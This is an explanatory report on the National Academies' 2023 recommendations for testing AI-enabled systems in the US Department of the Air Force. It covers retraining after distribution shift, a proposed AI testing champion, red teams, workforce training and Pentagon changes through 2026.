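# The National Academies' 2023 recommendations on staffing, equipping and leading AI testing in the US Air Force

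## What the committee was asked and why AI did not fit the existing test system

Test and evaluation means running a system under set conditions to collect data, then judging from the data whether the system does what it should. The US Department of the Air Force, which contains the Air Force and the Space Force, has tested aircraft, missiles and sensors this way for more than 70 years. In September 2023, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofit institutions that advise the country on technical questions, concluded that the department could not yet do the same for AI-enabled systems. These are weapons, sensors or decision aids that contain at least one AI model. The committee's report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), makes 18 recommendations on who should lead and carry out this testing,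 what equipment testers should use, and what research the department should fund.

### The study and its authors

The request came from the 96th Test Wing, which tests air-delivered weapons and command systems at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and from Air Force Materiel Command, to which the wing belongs. They wanted to know whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI-enabled systems rigorously, under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The committee received three tasks:

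- compare the department's testing methods with those of commercial industry;
- consider examples of "AI corruption" in operation and under cyberattack;
- recommend areas of science and technology that might help to detect and reduce such corruption.

The committee defined corruption broadly, as any manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software, deliberate or not, that causes missing or wrong results, degrades the system, or exposes hidden information. The definition covers heavy rain that distorts a sensor's input as well as attacks by hackers.

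None of the tasks mentions leadership, staffing or budgets, which take up a large part of the recommendations. The National Academies committee explained in its closing chapter that the answers to the three questions overlapped too much to separate. It had also come to think that the department's bureaucracy was as much of an obstacle as the technology. This goes beyond a strict reading of the brief, but a comparison with industry probably had to cover more than methods, because industry's methods depend on people and computing that the department did not have.

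May Casterline of the chip company NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the committee. Fourteen people served on it, three of them only until December 2022, and most came from universities, national laboratories, and technology or defense firms. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was also a member. Two of the main bodies of evidence are connected to committee members. The account of commercial practice relies on briefings and diagrams from NVIDIA, and the main military case study is Project Maven, whose lessons Shanahan used when he set up a test directorate at the Joint AI Center. An outside comparison would have been more convincing, though these connections don't make either account wrong.

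The committee first met in April 2022, held a workshop that June, visited Eglin and kept gathering evidence into early 2023. The Academies announced the result on September 7, 2023, in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023).

### How the Air Force tests an aircraft

For aircraft and aircraft systems the order of work is fixed. The committee set it out in the report's third chapter, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) (DAF stands for Department of the Air Force):

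1. The office that manages the program writes a test and evaluation master plan. The plan contains the thresholds that the system must reach, the criteria for judging it, and the points at which officials decide whether to go on.
2. In developmental testing, engineers check during design and development that the system meets its technical specification and the contract. They test components, subsystems, and the integration of hardware with software. If the system fails, they go back to the design.
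3. In operational testing, representative users try to accomplish the mission with the system, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A system that fails here returns to developmental testing.
4. A system that passes goes to the field. The department declares "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can employ it effectively. It declares "full operational capability", often several years later, when the system can perform all its intended missions.

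That last milestone marks the completion of both development and testing. The sequence, in other words, has an end.

Three organizations, which the committee calls the Tri-Center, do most of the Air Force's testing. The Air Force Test Center, under Air Force Materiel Command, does developmental testing. It includes the 96th Test Wing, the Test Pilot School, and the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California, which flies more than 1,900 test missions a year. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center is the service's independent test agency. It employs more than 670 people, reports directly to Air Force headquarters, and tests new systems under operationally realistic conditions, according to its fact sheet, *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center*. The US Air Force Warfare Center in Nevada reports to Air Combat Command. It combines operational testing with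 tactics development and advanced training, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *U.S. Air Force Warfare Center*.

### Why a tested model does not stay tested

The sequence works because an aircraft in service is mostly the same aircraft that the testers approved. Testing gives less assurance about how a machine-learning model will behave in service. The model's behavior comes largely from its training data, and a good test score shows only how it does on data like those in the test. The score will hold in the field only if the data cover the conditions there. They never fully do, as the committee explained in the report's second chapter, *Definitions and Perspectives* (National Academies, 2023), because the world is varied and keeps changing, rare events are hard to record, and nobody can collect real data on a situation that has not yet occurred.

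A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Many shifts happen slowly, as when the landscape in satellite images changes or dirt builds up on a sensor. A routine update to the sensor's software can also cause one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls detecting these shifts a major challenge, because models cannot reliably detect unfamiliar input. They still return an answer, and accuracy can fall without any warning. Olivia Brown of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told the committee's 2022 workshop that deployed systems often performed much worse than expected from their tests. Her remark appears in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which records individual opinions rather than a consensus.

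The usual remedy is to retrain the model on data from the new conditions. Each retraining produces a new version that someone must test and redeploy, and the process repeats for as long as the model stays in service. Developmental and operational testing then overlap, because data from use in the field goes into the next round of development.

The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) states in its fourth chapter that "Most current AI models do not learn by themselves in the field", although other parts of the report describe AI as "self-learning" and the summary lists continual learning in the field among the main differences from older systems. Developers train and test most models before deploying them. Most are also deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Their behavior varies because of noisy sensors, lost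 data and weather, and theory is a poor guide to how a model will respond to such disturbances. At the workshop Chad Bieber, a tester from the Pentagon's data and AI office, likewise said that the algorithms his group received did not change once deployed. Testers therefore typically deal with a series of fixed models, each used in changing conditions and later replaced. This is more tractable than testing a weapon that changes its own model in flight, because testers can hold back each replacement until it passes.

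The old system was less rigid than the four steps suggest. At Eglin, developmental and operational testers already work on aircraft software under one commander in a combined test force, which the National Academies summary cites as a useful reference point. The committee held that existing processes fail for AI and software because they "were not designed to be applied" to them, but it accepted that the basic principles of systems engineering carry over to AI. The biggest changes are in how often the engineering cycle repeats and who has to run it.

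### One detector through one winter

The committee mentioned in passing that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in such weather. Suppose a contractor builds a detector that finds vehicles in aerial images and trains it only on images from mild weather, and the test plan requires 90 percent accuracy. All figures in this example are invented.

| Version of the detector | Accuracy in mild weather | Accuracy in freezing weather |
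|---|---|---|
| 1: trained on mild-weather images | 93% | 61% |
| 2: version 1 trained further on winter images only | 79% | 92% |
| 3: retrained on both sets of images | 92% | 91% |

Version 1 passes because the test images also come from mild weather, and the department fields it. In January it starts to miss vehicles under snow.

First, someone monitoring the detector has to notice the drop, for instance because the analysts who check its output overrule it more and more often. The unit then needs the images, so the aircraft must have recorded them along with the model's output. Some developers of self-driving cars limit the volume of data by recording only when the driver's actions differ from the AI's output. Finally, people label the winter images, and engineers retrain the model.

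Suppose the engineers take the quick route and train version 1 further on the winter images alone. Training changes the same internal numbers that hold what the model learned before, so improving on snow can make it worse on grass and asphalt. Version 2 scores 92 percent in freezing weather, and a tester who checks only the new conditions will approve it. In spring, it makes three times as many errors as version 1 (21 in every 100 images, up from 7). Testing only the old conditions would not solve the problem, because version 1 would pass again despite its winter fault. A single average over mixed images can also mislead. If nine in ten test images show winter, version 2 averages 90.7 percent and passes the threshold. The fault shows up only in separate scores for each condition, which lead the engineers to version 3.

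The committee therefore wanted every retrained model tested under both previous and newly observed conditions. Software engineers call this regression testing, which means checking that a change has not broken something that used to work.

The committee ran a similar thought experiment on the department's own process. It assumed that the data were collected and labeled, the requirements were reasonable, and both test communities had the infrastructure they needed. The process still failed at the handover, because the operational unit that receives the model "to employ and maintain" has no capacity to monitor, retrain or re-certify it and no staff trained to do so.

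A case similar to version 2 has occurred in practice. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, applied commercial computer vision to drone video. Its team tested every update on data that the vendors had never seen. The National Academies committee recounted that in 2019 or 2020, an update to a fielded model scored worse than the previous version, though all earlier updates had brought improvements. Testing on more data gave the same result. The users needed the update at once, and the test might have been at fault, but the team held the update back. It then found that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had delivered an insufficiently tested version. Although the cause was staff turnover rather than weather or distribution shift, the case supports the narrower point that an update can make a model worse, and that a buyer with its own test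 data can catch this before the users do.

Deciding how much testing each update needs is harder. For systems that are critical to a mission or to safety, the committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that any substantive update needs an operational test before fielding. It suggested a shortened test, which could be run in a digital twin, a software representation accurate enough to stand in for the physical system. For other systems, it said the amount of testing should depend on the scope of the change, and it expected later updates to need less. It offered no rule for measuring that scope, which is difficult because, as in the example, a modest batch of winter images can undo much of what a model did well.

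### The committee's diagnosis

The department had little experience with any of this. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted 80 Air Force and Space Force projects with AI in April 2021, 74 funded with research and development money and only six with procurement money. Outside classified work, the committee found no major acquisition program that had yet adopted modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

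Without common standards, each project devised its own tests, an approach the committee called ad hoc. The committee found no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and sustaining AI, no formal AI testing guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, and no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." The projects it reviewed mostly followed sound commercial practice, and it judged the department no further behind than most other government bodies. But it objected that methods invented project by project are inconsistent and do not scale.

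The evidence for this comes mainly from briefings, interviews and a site visit. The committee admitted that the department's methods were hard to assess because testing was ad hoc and lacked formal guidance. The evidence is enough to show that the department lacked a common process, but not how many faulty models got through as a result.

### The 18 recommendations and their timetable

The recommendations follow the order of the report's chapters. By subject they fall into five groups.

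| Subject | Numbers | What the department should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 3-2, 4-1 | Make AI testing a priority throughout a system's life; appoint one senior official, the "AI testing champion", to lead it |
| Workforce and culture | 4-6, 4-7 | Establish what AI testing skills it has, which nobody knew; train people and track them through their careers |
| Computing and data | 3-1, 4-5 | Adapt commercial systems for training models; invest in computing, storage and data collection |
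| Process and acquisition | 2-1, 3-3, 3-4, 3-5, 4-2, 4-3 | Measure how well people and AI work together; draw on a draft international report on AI in safety functions; define AI assurance; standardize tests for the main AI risks; buy AI more flexibly; build AI and its testing into programs of record (acquisition programs with their own approved requirements and budget line) |
| Security and research | 4-4, 5-1, 5-2, 6-1, 6-2, 6-3 | Set up red teams, which play the adversary to find weaknesses first; apply the Pentagon's "zero trust" security strategy; fund research on resistance to attack, trustworthy AI and synthetic data |

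The committee set a timetable only for the seven recommendations of chapter 4. It thought the department could immediately appoint the champion, place core AI test training under the Air Force Test Center, and commit to independent red teams. It placed most of the rest within three to five years, including the new approach to acquisition, the data strategy, wider AI education, and the transfer of people with AI skills into the test organizations. It placed a settled culture of AI testing and the coordination of investment with the red teams' findings beyond five years. The committee said these periods were not definitive and might prove too cautious or too ambitious. The three-to-five-year period, counted from publication, began in September 2026.

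## One senior official responsible for AI testing

The National Academies committee thought the department could act on some steps at once, the first of which was to appoint a senior official responsible for AI testing. In Finding 4-1, it concluded that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had enough authority to change AI testing across the department. The three test organizations have different superiors, so a dispute between them over, say, who retests a retrained model could reach the Secretary or the service chiefs.

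### The post

In Recommendation 4-1, the committee asked the Secretary and the chiefs to designate a general or a senior civilian executive as the AI testing champion. The champion would report to the Secretary, also answer to both chiefs, and make changes on their behalf. The committee wanted someone with long experience in both AI and testing, including testing frequently updated software and how people work with machines. The champion would make sure that programs plan and pay for AI testing from the start. The champion would also need staff and money, though the committee did not say how much money.

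May Casterline, the committee's co-chair, told Federal News Network that testing turned out to involve so many parts of the department that "you really need a single person" with the responsibility and authority to make it rigorous.

In a footnote to the National Academies summary, the committee left open the official's title, whether the official should be a general or a civilian, and whether the post should sit in one of the three test organizations or elsewhere. The committee also saw possible benefits in having separate officials for the Air Force and the Space Force. It asked the department to compare the options and choose quickly. The choices matter because an official inside the Air Force Test Center would belong to one of the organizations whose roles he or she has to divide. Two officials would need someone above them to settle their disagreements, which would bring back the problem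 in Finding 4-1.

In 2022 the department gave the commander of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin a second job, as chief of AI test and operations in its own Chief Data and AI Office. The committee welcomed this but judged that the commander, normally a colonel, did not have enough authority to change the whole department. For example, only more senior leaders can fix a funding problem that the commander pointed out. Eglin's ranges charge their customers for tests under a model that Congress prescribed, which is too slow when an urgent AI test needs money immediately.

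The committee rejected, in one sentence, the idea of giving the role to the department's Chief Data and AI Officer, because the job needs specialist knowledge of testing. That officer's office dates from 2017 and took on AI in 2021, according to Hansen's *Air Force Names Col. Bryan Sparkman Deputy CDAO*. The committee still expected the two offices to work closely together, since AI testing depends on data. It could also have cited a conflict of interest, because an office that promotes AI would be in charge of finding out whether the AI works.

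### The champion's duties

The champion would first define in writing the responsibilities of the operational units, the department's Chief Data and AI Office, the three test organizations, and a planned Space Force test agency.

An early priority would be to decide how much testing is enough. The committee thought this depends on the scope of an update, urgency, the maturity of the technology, and the risks of acting and of not acting. It also considered how much risk users are willing to accept. In return, testers would have to tell users plainly how the system performed, where its limits are and how it might fail. A single rule for all systems would probably do harm. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that a personnel tool and a weapon need very different tests, and that lumping them together would slow the department down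 (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The champion would issue common guidance, such as a 2022 handbook by the department's joint program with MIT on how to buy AI, and standard contract terms on training data and intellectual property. The champion would also be responsible for training testers.

Urgent changes to fielded AI models need their own procedure. The department has fast procedures for changing other equipment. For example, a unit can request emergency reprogramming of an electronic warfare system, and the cyber incident response plan can trigger changes to cyber systems. The committee wanted leaders to study these procedures before designing one for AI, which would have to specify the data, retraining and extra testing that an urgent update requires.

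The committee's Recommendation 4-4 called for dedicated red teams. These teams would imitate a rival military's current and future capabilities and assume attacks at every stage, from poisoned training data to cyberattacks on systems in use. Testers would then evaluate systems against the threats the red teams uncovered, and the department would direct its investments at the weaknesses. The committee compared the teams to "red air", the pilots who play the enemy in air combat training.

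The committee wanted the red teams to be independent, but also to be part of the testing organization and under the champion's direction. They would be independent of developers and program offices, but not of the champion. A team that broke into a system tested under the champion's guidance would have to report this to the champion. A second reporting line, perhaps directly to the Secretary, would help, but the committee did not propose one.

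### Flexible requirements first, programs of record later

Testers need to know what a system is supposed to achieve. The Pentagon's formal requirements process at the time, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, set mostly static performance measures during design. The committee expected this to delay AI projects and feared that officials would reject a system for missing one narrow requirement, even if it performed better than expected. In Recommendation 4-2, it therefore proposed linking AI products, where possible, to requirements the Pentagon had already approved, then developing the products in short cycles with constant user feedback.

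Project Maven had worked this way, as the National Academies case study and the later chapter on requirements describe. Its team searched the databases of approved requirements for known shortfalls in processing drone video, then looked for commercial algorithms that could help. There was no formal performance requirement for the AI model itself. The team checked the data, tested each model, tested it again with the other software in a laboratory, and tried it in live flights. The users then accepted the model if they and the team agreed that it performed adequately in operational conditions, compared with working without AI.

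None of the users had worked with AI before, so the team had to explain its measurements in plain terms. These included precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. In an invented example, a video shows 100 vehicles, and the model has 90 percent recall and 75 percent precision. The model marks 120 objects, of which 90 are vehicles and 30 are false alarms, and it misses ten vehicles. Analysts can compare those ten misses with the number they miss unaided, and judge whether checking 30 false alarms is worth the effort.

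The committee admitted that under the looser approach, performance targets can be too broad and the contract may not match what users need. It thought continuous dialogue between developers, users, buyers and testers would substantially reduce these risks. But dialogue may not be enough when users are in a hurry, as they were for the faulty update that Maven's team held back.

In Recommendation 4-3, the committee wanted the department, in the longer term, to build AI into programs of record and include its testing in the master plan for the host weapon, instead of adding AI to finished systems. This would give AI a stable place in budgets and test schedules, but it would also tie AI to slower hardware. One speaker told the committee that a delay in flight testing had held up the test of an AI component, and another described a program owner who severely restricted updates to an AI component.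 The committee proposed doing much of the AI testing separately, before the test of the complete weapon, and integrating only "where it makes sense operationally". The champion would still face a difficult negotiation in each program, because the rigid requirements that Recommendation 4-2 tries to avoid are most common in programs of record.

### The precedent

The committee's main evidence that a champion can succeed is one earlier appointment. A National Academies study of Air Force experimentation, begun in 2015, recommended above all that one person at the top take responsibility for the work. General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force chief of staff, gave this responsibility to General Ellen Pawlikowski, the head of Air Force Materiel Command. She set up a group for development planning and experimentation that reported to her, while a new council on capability development reported to Welsh.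 The committee called this a great success and said the group was still stimulating innovation in 2023.

The committee offered no measurements of that success, and the case differs from the proposed one in important ways. Welsh chartered both bodies before the study had finished, so the Air Force's leaders evidently wanted the change. Pawlikowski also had a large command, with its own staff and money, before she took on the task. A new champion might have neither, and would have to redistribute work among established organizations. The precedent supports giving the job to a powerful commander more than it supports creating a new post. The committee also mentioned a digital transformation office in the same command, but it was too new to judge. The committee discussed no champion who had failed.

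A later case at the Pentagon suggests that an official would need staff as well as a mandate to be the champion the committee described. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

### Speed and independence

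The committee also wanted the champion to help build a "more risk-tolerant" testing culture, which it expected to speed up AI adoption. It did not discuss whether the champion could also protect testers who want to stop a system.

If tests are slow because testers lack computers, data or clear rules, the champion can make them faster without making them weaker. Maven's testers belonged to a project meant to field AI quickly, and it still held back a bad update, but that depended on the judgment of the people in charge at the time. For ordinary weapons, the Air Force relies on the independence of its operational test center, which is a more durable protection. A champion with power over all three test organizations could weaken that independence. It would probably be safest for the champion to control methods, tools and training, and for the operational test center to keep the final judgment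 on each system. The committee left the champion to decide how to divide these responsibilities.

### What happened after 2023

No public record up to December 2026 shows that the department appointed a champion. In April 2026, the Air Force announced a reorganization under a Chief Modernization Officer, whose four areas are force design, mission integration, requirements and investment priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Nominates First-Ever Chief Modernization Officer*. Testing is not among them, but a champion would have one main person to deal with on the Air Force's requirements, which could make Recommendation 4-2 easier to carry out.

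The Pentagon has produced some of the guidance that the committee wanted. In February 2025 its developmental test office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It advises government test teams to join projects early, help write testable requirements, use mathematical proof methods alongside physical tests, and inform decisions on how troops will use the system. It concentrates on machine learning and leaves the problems of generative AI to later editions. A champion could adopt the guidebook as a common text, but it is advice, not policy. The same office states on an undated web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that formally approved policy "is not yet available".

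Two months after the guidebook appeared, Jack Shanahan said that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI. He had served on the committee, so his statement does not independently confirm its findings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that nobody tests conventional systems better than the US military, but that AI updates may arrive within hours or days. He suggested that specially qualified people in the units might have to test these updates in wartime. He also warned that the race with China could lead the military to field systems that then fail in battle. If units did the testing, the champion would decide who is qualified to run tests instead of running them centrally.

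The Pentagon has since reorganized two offices that the committee's plan relied on. One is its data and AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 14, 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion and quotes Shanahan's view that it signals to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters expected closer links between research and use, and Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now move much faster. The committee had wanted the department to use this office's test software, contracts and red-team handbook. The office now has the same parent organization as the people who wrote the 2025 guidebook,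 which could help them agree on common guidance, but it has less direct access to the Pentagon's leaders.

The cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office are more damaging to the plan. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" as the reason. The table shows the office's authorized civilian posts, as reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

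| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. The testing office also oversaw fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The changes streamlined some processes, but remaining staff told GAO they had to oversee more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The committee had expected the testing office to adapt the AI test frameworks of the Pentagon's data and AI office and issue them to all the services. It had also modeled the red teams it proposed on the testing office's cyber red teams, so the partial recovery in cyber posts is encouraging for Recommendation 4-4.

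Outsiders can also see less of the results. According to Warren's letter, which Terrill (2026) also covered in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026. The committee had cited one of these reports when it described the cyber red teams.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, treats testing partly as an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the strategy lists testing and certification rules among possible "blockers" and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The strategy also makes the ability to use vendors' newest models within 30 days of public release a main criterion in future purchases. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers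 to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks". The committee was also impatient with slow procedures, but it proposed faster and more frequent testing. A champion's guidance would be policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive it, including any rule on how much testing is enough.

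## Building a workforce that can test AI

More frequent testing requires people who know how to do it, and in 2023 the department did not know how many it had. Several speakers told the National Academies committee that there was no baseline of AI skills, let alone of experience in testing AI. Recommendations 4-6 and 4-7 address this gap and together amount to a sequence of six steps: surveying existing skills, training people in tiers, recording their skills in personnel codes, moving qualified people into testing, placing some of them in operational units, and tracking them through their careers.

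A hypothetical airman, Sergeant Ortiz, repairs radars on fighter aircraft. She earned a computer science degree in the evenings and has taken an online course in machine learning. Her personnel record lists her as a radar technician, so a test wing looking for people with her computing skills would not find her.

### The skills survey

The committee wanted to survey AI skills across the whole department and suggested adapting an existing program, the Computer Language Self-Assessment. The Air Force developed this self-paced set of online programming tests and exercises in 2019. Air University, which provides the service's professional education, runs it for active-duty, reserve and civilian personnel. In an adapted version, people would enter their AI and AI testing skills, courses and certificates. The committee called this imperfect but the quickest way to get a baseline, and noted that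 the survey could also ask who wants to become an AI tester. Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, had already argued for making more use of the AI talent inside the Pentagon.

When Ortiz fills in the survey, the department learns about her. But the resulting list may be unreliable, because people enter their own skills on the form without being tested. Despite its name, the programming assessment does test people. Errors matter more when a skill is rare. Suppose 10,000 people answer, and 200 of them can test an AI model. If four in five of those 200 report the skill, the list includes 160 of them. If one in twenty of the other 9,800 overrate themselves, it also includes 490 people who can't do the job, so only about a quarter of the names are useful. Keeping some exercises, such as working out a model's recall from its detections,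 would remove many of the wrong entries.

Counting AI workers also requires defining who they are. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published three months after the committee's report, concluded that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that need AI skills. When the Joint AI Center interviewed 16 defense organizations about their AI staff in September 2021, 11 gave the lack of a definition as a reason for not having started a workforce strategy. The center then surveyed civilians who said they did AI work. Of the 93 who replied, about a quarter were operations researchers, and the rest included computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The sample was too small and self-selected to represent the Pentagon, but it supports the committee's case for asking people directly, because job titles alone would miss many people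 who do AI work.

GAO asked the Pentagon to assign responsibility for defining and counting its AI workforce, set a timeline, and make its workforce plans consistent. The Pentagon planned to finish coding AI work roles by September 2026 and the remaining steps by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. In its last update in September 2025, GAO listed all three recommendations as open, with the third partly addressed.

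### Training in tiers

Air University and the department's joint AI program with MIT already taught digital skills in three tiers, and the committee suggested the same arrangement for AI testing:

- The first tier consists of online courses in basic digital skills from Digital University, a joint venture of the Air and Space Forces.
- The second is for basic practitioners and mid-level managers.
- The third offers in-depth training, up to formal recognition as an expert.

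Ortiz could skip most of the first tier. Her later training would also depend on her job. She would have to produce test results, while a general might need only to judge what conclusions they can support. In 2020 the Pentagon divided its entire workforce into six groups by the AI education they need: Lead AI, Drive AI, Create AI, Employ AI, Facilitate AI and Embed AI. The groups include people who build AI tools, people who run them for users, and people who change policy and culture. The committee wanted the department to use these groups when designing courses on AI testing, though it did not say where testers belong.

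The committee suggested law school as a model for training testers. All law students learn the same core subjects before they specialize in an area such as contract or criminal law. Testers would likewise take a common course at the Air Force Test Center and then specialize in AI, either there or at an institution such as the Air Force Institute of Technology or the Defense Acquisition University. Ortiz would first learn how to plan a test, and then how to plan one for a model that is retrained every few weeks. Like lawyers, she would have to keep taking courses, which the committee thought even more important in AI because the technology changes quickly.

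By 2023, the Defense Acquisition University had introduced short credentials for particular jobs, and the first set covered the testing of AI, autonomous systems and software. These supplemented basic certification, which staff complete within three years of starting a job, or five at the practitioner level. The 96th Operations Group at Eglin was developing courses to teach testers about autonomous weapons and how people work with machines. For more advanced training, the committee cited an Air Force Materiel Command course for acquisition instructors, which already had separate parts on traditional testing and emerging technologies.

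### Who should teach the testers

The committee wanted the Test Center to be in charge of core AI test training, with outside research centers running the courses under the champion's oversight. These centers are nonprofits, many of them at universities, that do research for the government under long-term contracts. The committee wanted to use them because few organizations in the department knew enough about both AI and testing. People with substantial experience of both, including some from industry and academia, would write the curriculum. The committee expected this to work better than relying mainly on retraining current testers.

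It gave no evidence for that expectation, and many of its members came from the kind of institution that would receive the work. In a footnote, it accepted that a mix of experienced testers and AI specialists could be useful. Elsewhere it asked test leaders to seek volunteers among their own staff for AI training, so in practice it recommended a mix.

In *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, Harper reported that Jon Elliott, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Chief Data and AI Office, described the same two routes. The Pentagon could hire AI specialists and teach them how the military tests, or teach its testers how AI works, including the mathematics of neural networks. People who already knew both were very hard to find. Each group also has something to unlearn. Testers, for example, can learn how reliable a truck is by driving it 5,000 miles around a track, but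 Elliott said this does not work for an autonomous vehicle, presumably because the track includes too few of the situations the vehicle will meet.

The Air Force Test Pilot School has since combined outside teachers with the service's own testers. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a two-week workshop at MIT in August 2025. Students and staff from the MQ-9 drone, B-52 and F-35 communities programmed and tested small robotic cars and applied machine learning to flight-test problems such as detecting anomalies. The first course was at Stanford in February. The school plans to alternate between Stanford in winter and MIT in summer so that every class attends one, but testers outside the school would not benefit. A two-week course should enable a pilot to ask contractors better questions, though it will not make the pilot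 a specialist.

### Tiers or training on demand

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, proposed another way of organizing AI education in August 2026. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, it wants the department to treat knowledge of technology as part of readiness for war in critical career fields, not as a niche skill or something people learn once. Officers and warrant officers (technical specialists) would receive "just-in-time" training in AI, data and cyber operations. They would earn short certificates that build on one another, partly while doing their normal jobs, and the department would consider the certificates in promotions and assignments.

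The committee organizes its training tiers by depth, while RAND times training to when the work requires it. RAND's approach takes people away from their units for less time and makes it easier to keep up with new models. It suits people who already understand the basics, such as a tester who knows statistics and must now evaluate a language model. It would be a poor substitute for the common course at the Test Center, because a newcomer can't learn to design a sound experiment in the week before the test. The two plans could be combined by offering RAND's certificates after that course, where they would serve much the same purpose as the committee's continuing education.

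RAND found few assessments of such certificates in military or government organizations, so it advised trying them out and measuring the results before expanding them. The committee proposed no comparable trial for its tiers, although it had no better evidence that they would produce competent testers. RAND's plan starts with officers and warrant officers, and Ortiz, an enlisted airman, would have to wait until the department extended it.

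The department's 2026 plans are closest to the first tier. David Wolfe, the Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force (CMSAF) and its senior enlisted leader, said in May that the service was preparing AI training for every airman, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*. In August the Air Education and Training Command made data and AI literacy an aim of its strategic guidance (AETC, 2026). Recommendation 4-6 also called for AI education at all levels, from generals to new recruits. But using AI in everyday work does not teach people how to test it.

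### Codes, postings and careers

Once Ortiz has finished her training, the department needs to be able to find her. The committee wanted the department to record AI and AI testing skills in both Air Force Specialty Codes, which give a person's main occupation, and special experience identifiers, which mark additional experience. With an identifier, Ortiz could still be listed as a radar technician and also turn up in a search for AI testers.

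The Air Force had created special experience identifiers for AI by the time of GAO's 2023 audit. It has also begun to code positions under a Pentagon-wide list of cyber, data and AI work roles. *Watch, Read* (2025) is a panel published by the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), an independent group that supports the Air Force and Space Force. In it, Timothy Beard, who helps manage the department's civilian cyber careers, said that a first round of coding data and AI positions the previous spring had brought "significant growth" in coded posts and people, but he gave no figures. He also said that the department lets each unit decide which work roles it needs, so two units may code similar jobs differently.

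Combining the records is laborious. Alfredo Rodriguez of the Pentagon's information office told the same panel that his team draws personnel data from ten systems across the services, and that some organizations still collect qualifications by hand. The Air Force's training command (AETC) says on its digital badges page that a working group there had to compile a list of relevant credentials because the department could not identify and report them in a form that decision-makers could use. The codes may also be too rigid. RAND's 2024 report *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Air Force Enlisted Skills Management System* examines whether the service's long-standing method of managing enlisted skills is flexible enough for its future needs.

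The committee proposed rebalancing the test force, with the champion using the survey to find people across the department and transfer them into testing. The chapter's text recommends doing this in the near term, but the timetable at the end puts it three to five years away. The committee did not say what a commander who loses a good radar technician would get in return.

After a few years at Eglin, Ortiz could join an operational squadron that uses an AI model and help test updates. The committee compared such postings to those of intelligence officers in flying squadrons. It said qualified testers would need only a supplementary course in AI, while people with a computing background who had never attended the Test Center would need training for the unit's particular work. These postings would make it easier to hand over a model, because the unit would have someone to monitor it.

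Ortiz's next posting could undo all this. People in the military change jobs often, and a personnel officer with an empty radar job may see her mainly as a radar technician. The committee wrote that the services could "ill-afford" to put AI testers in unrelated jobs, except where senior people need broader experience. It wanted the department to copy US Cyber Command, which had learned to track trained people and keep them in related posts. Longer postings might help, but their effect on careers is uncertain. Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Considering U.S. Air Force Culture When Modifying Career Development Pathways*, recommended following people on both career paths and comparing the outcomes, which would show whether staying in one job hurts the promotion chances of people like Ortiz.

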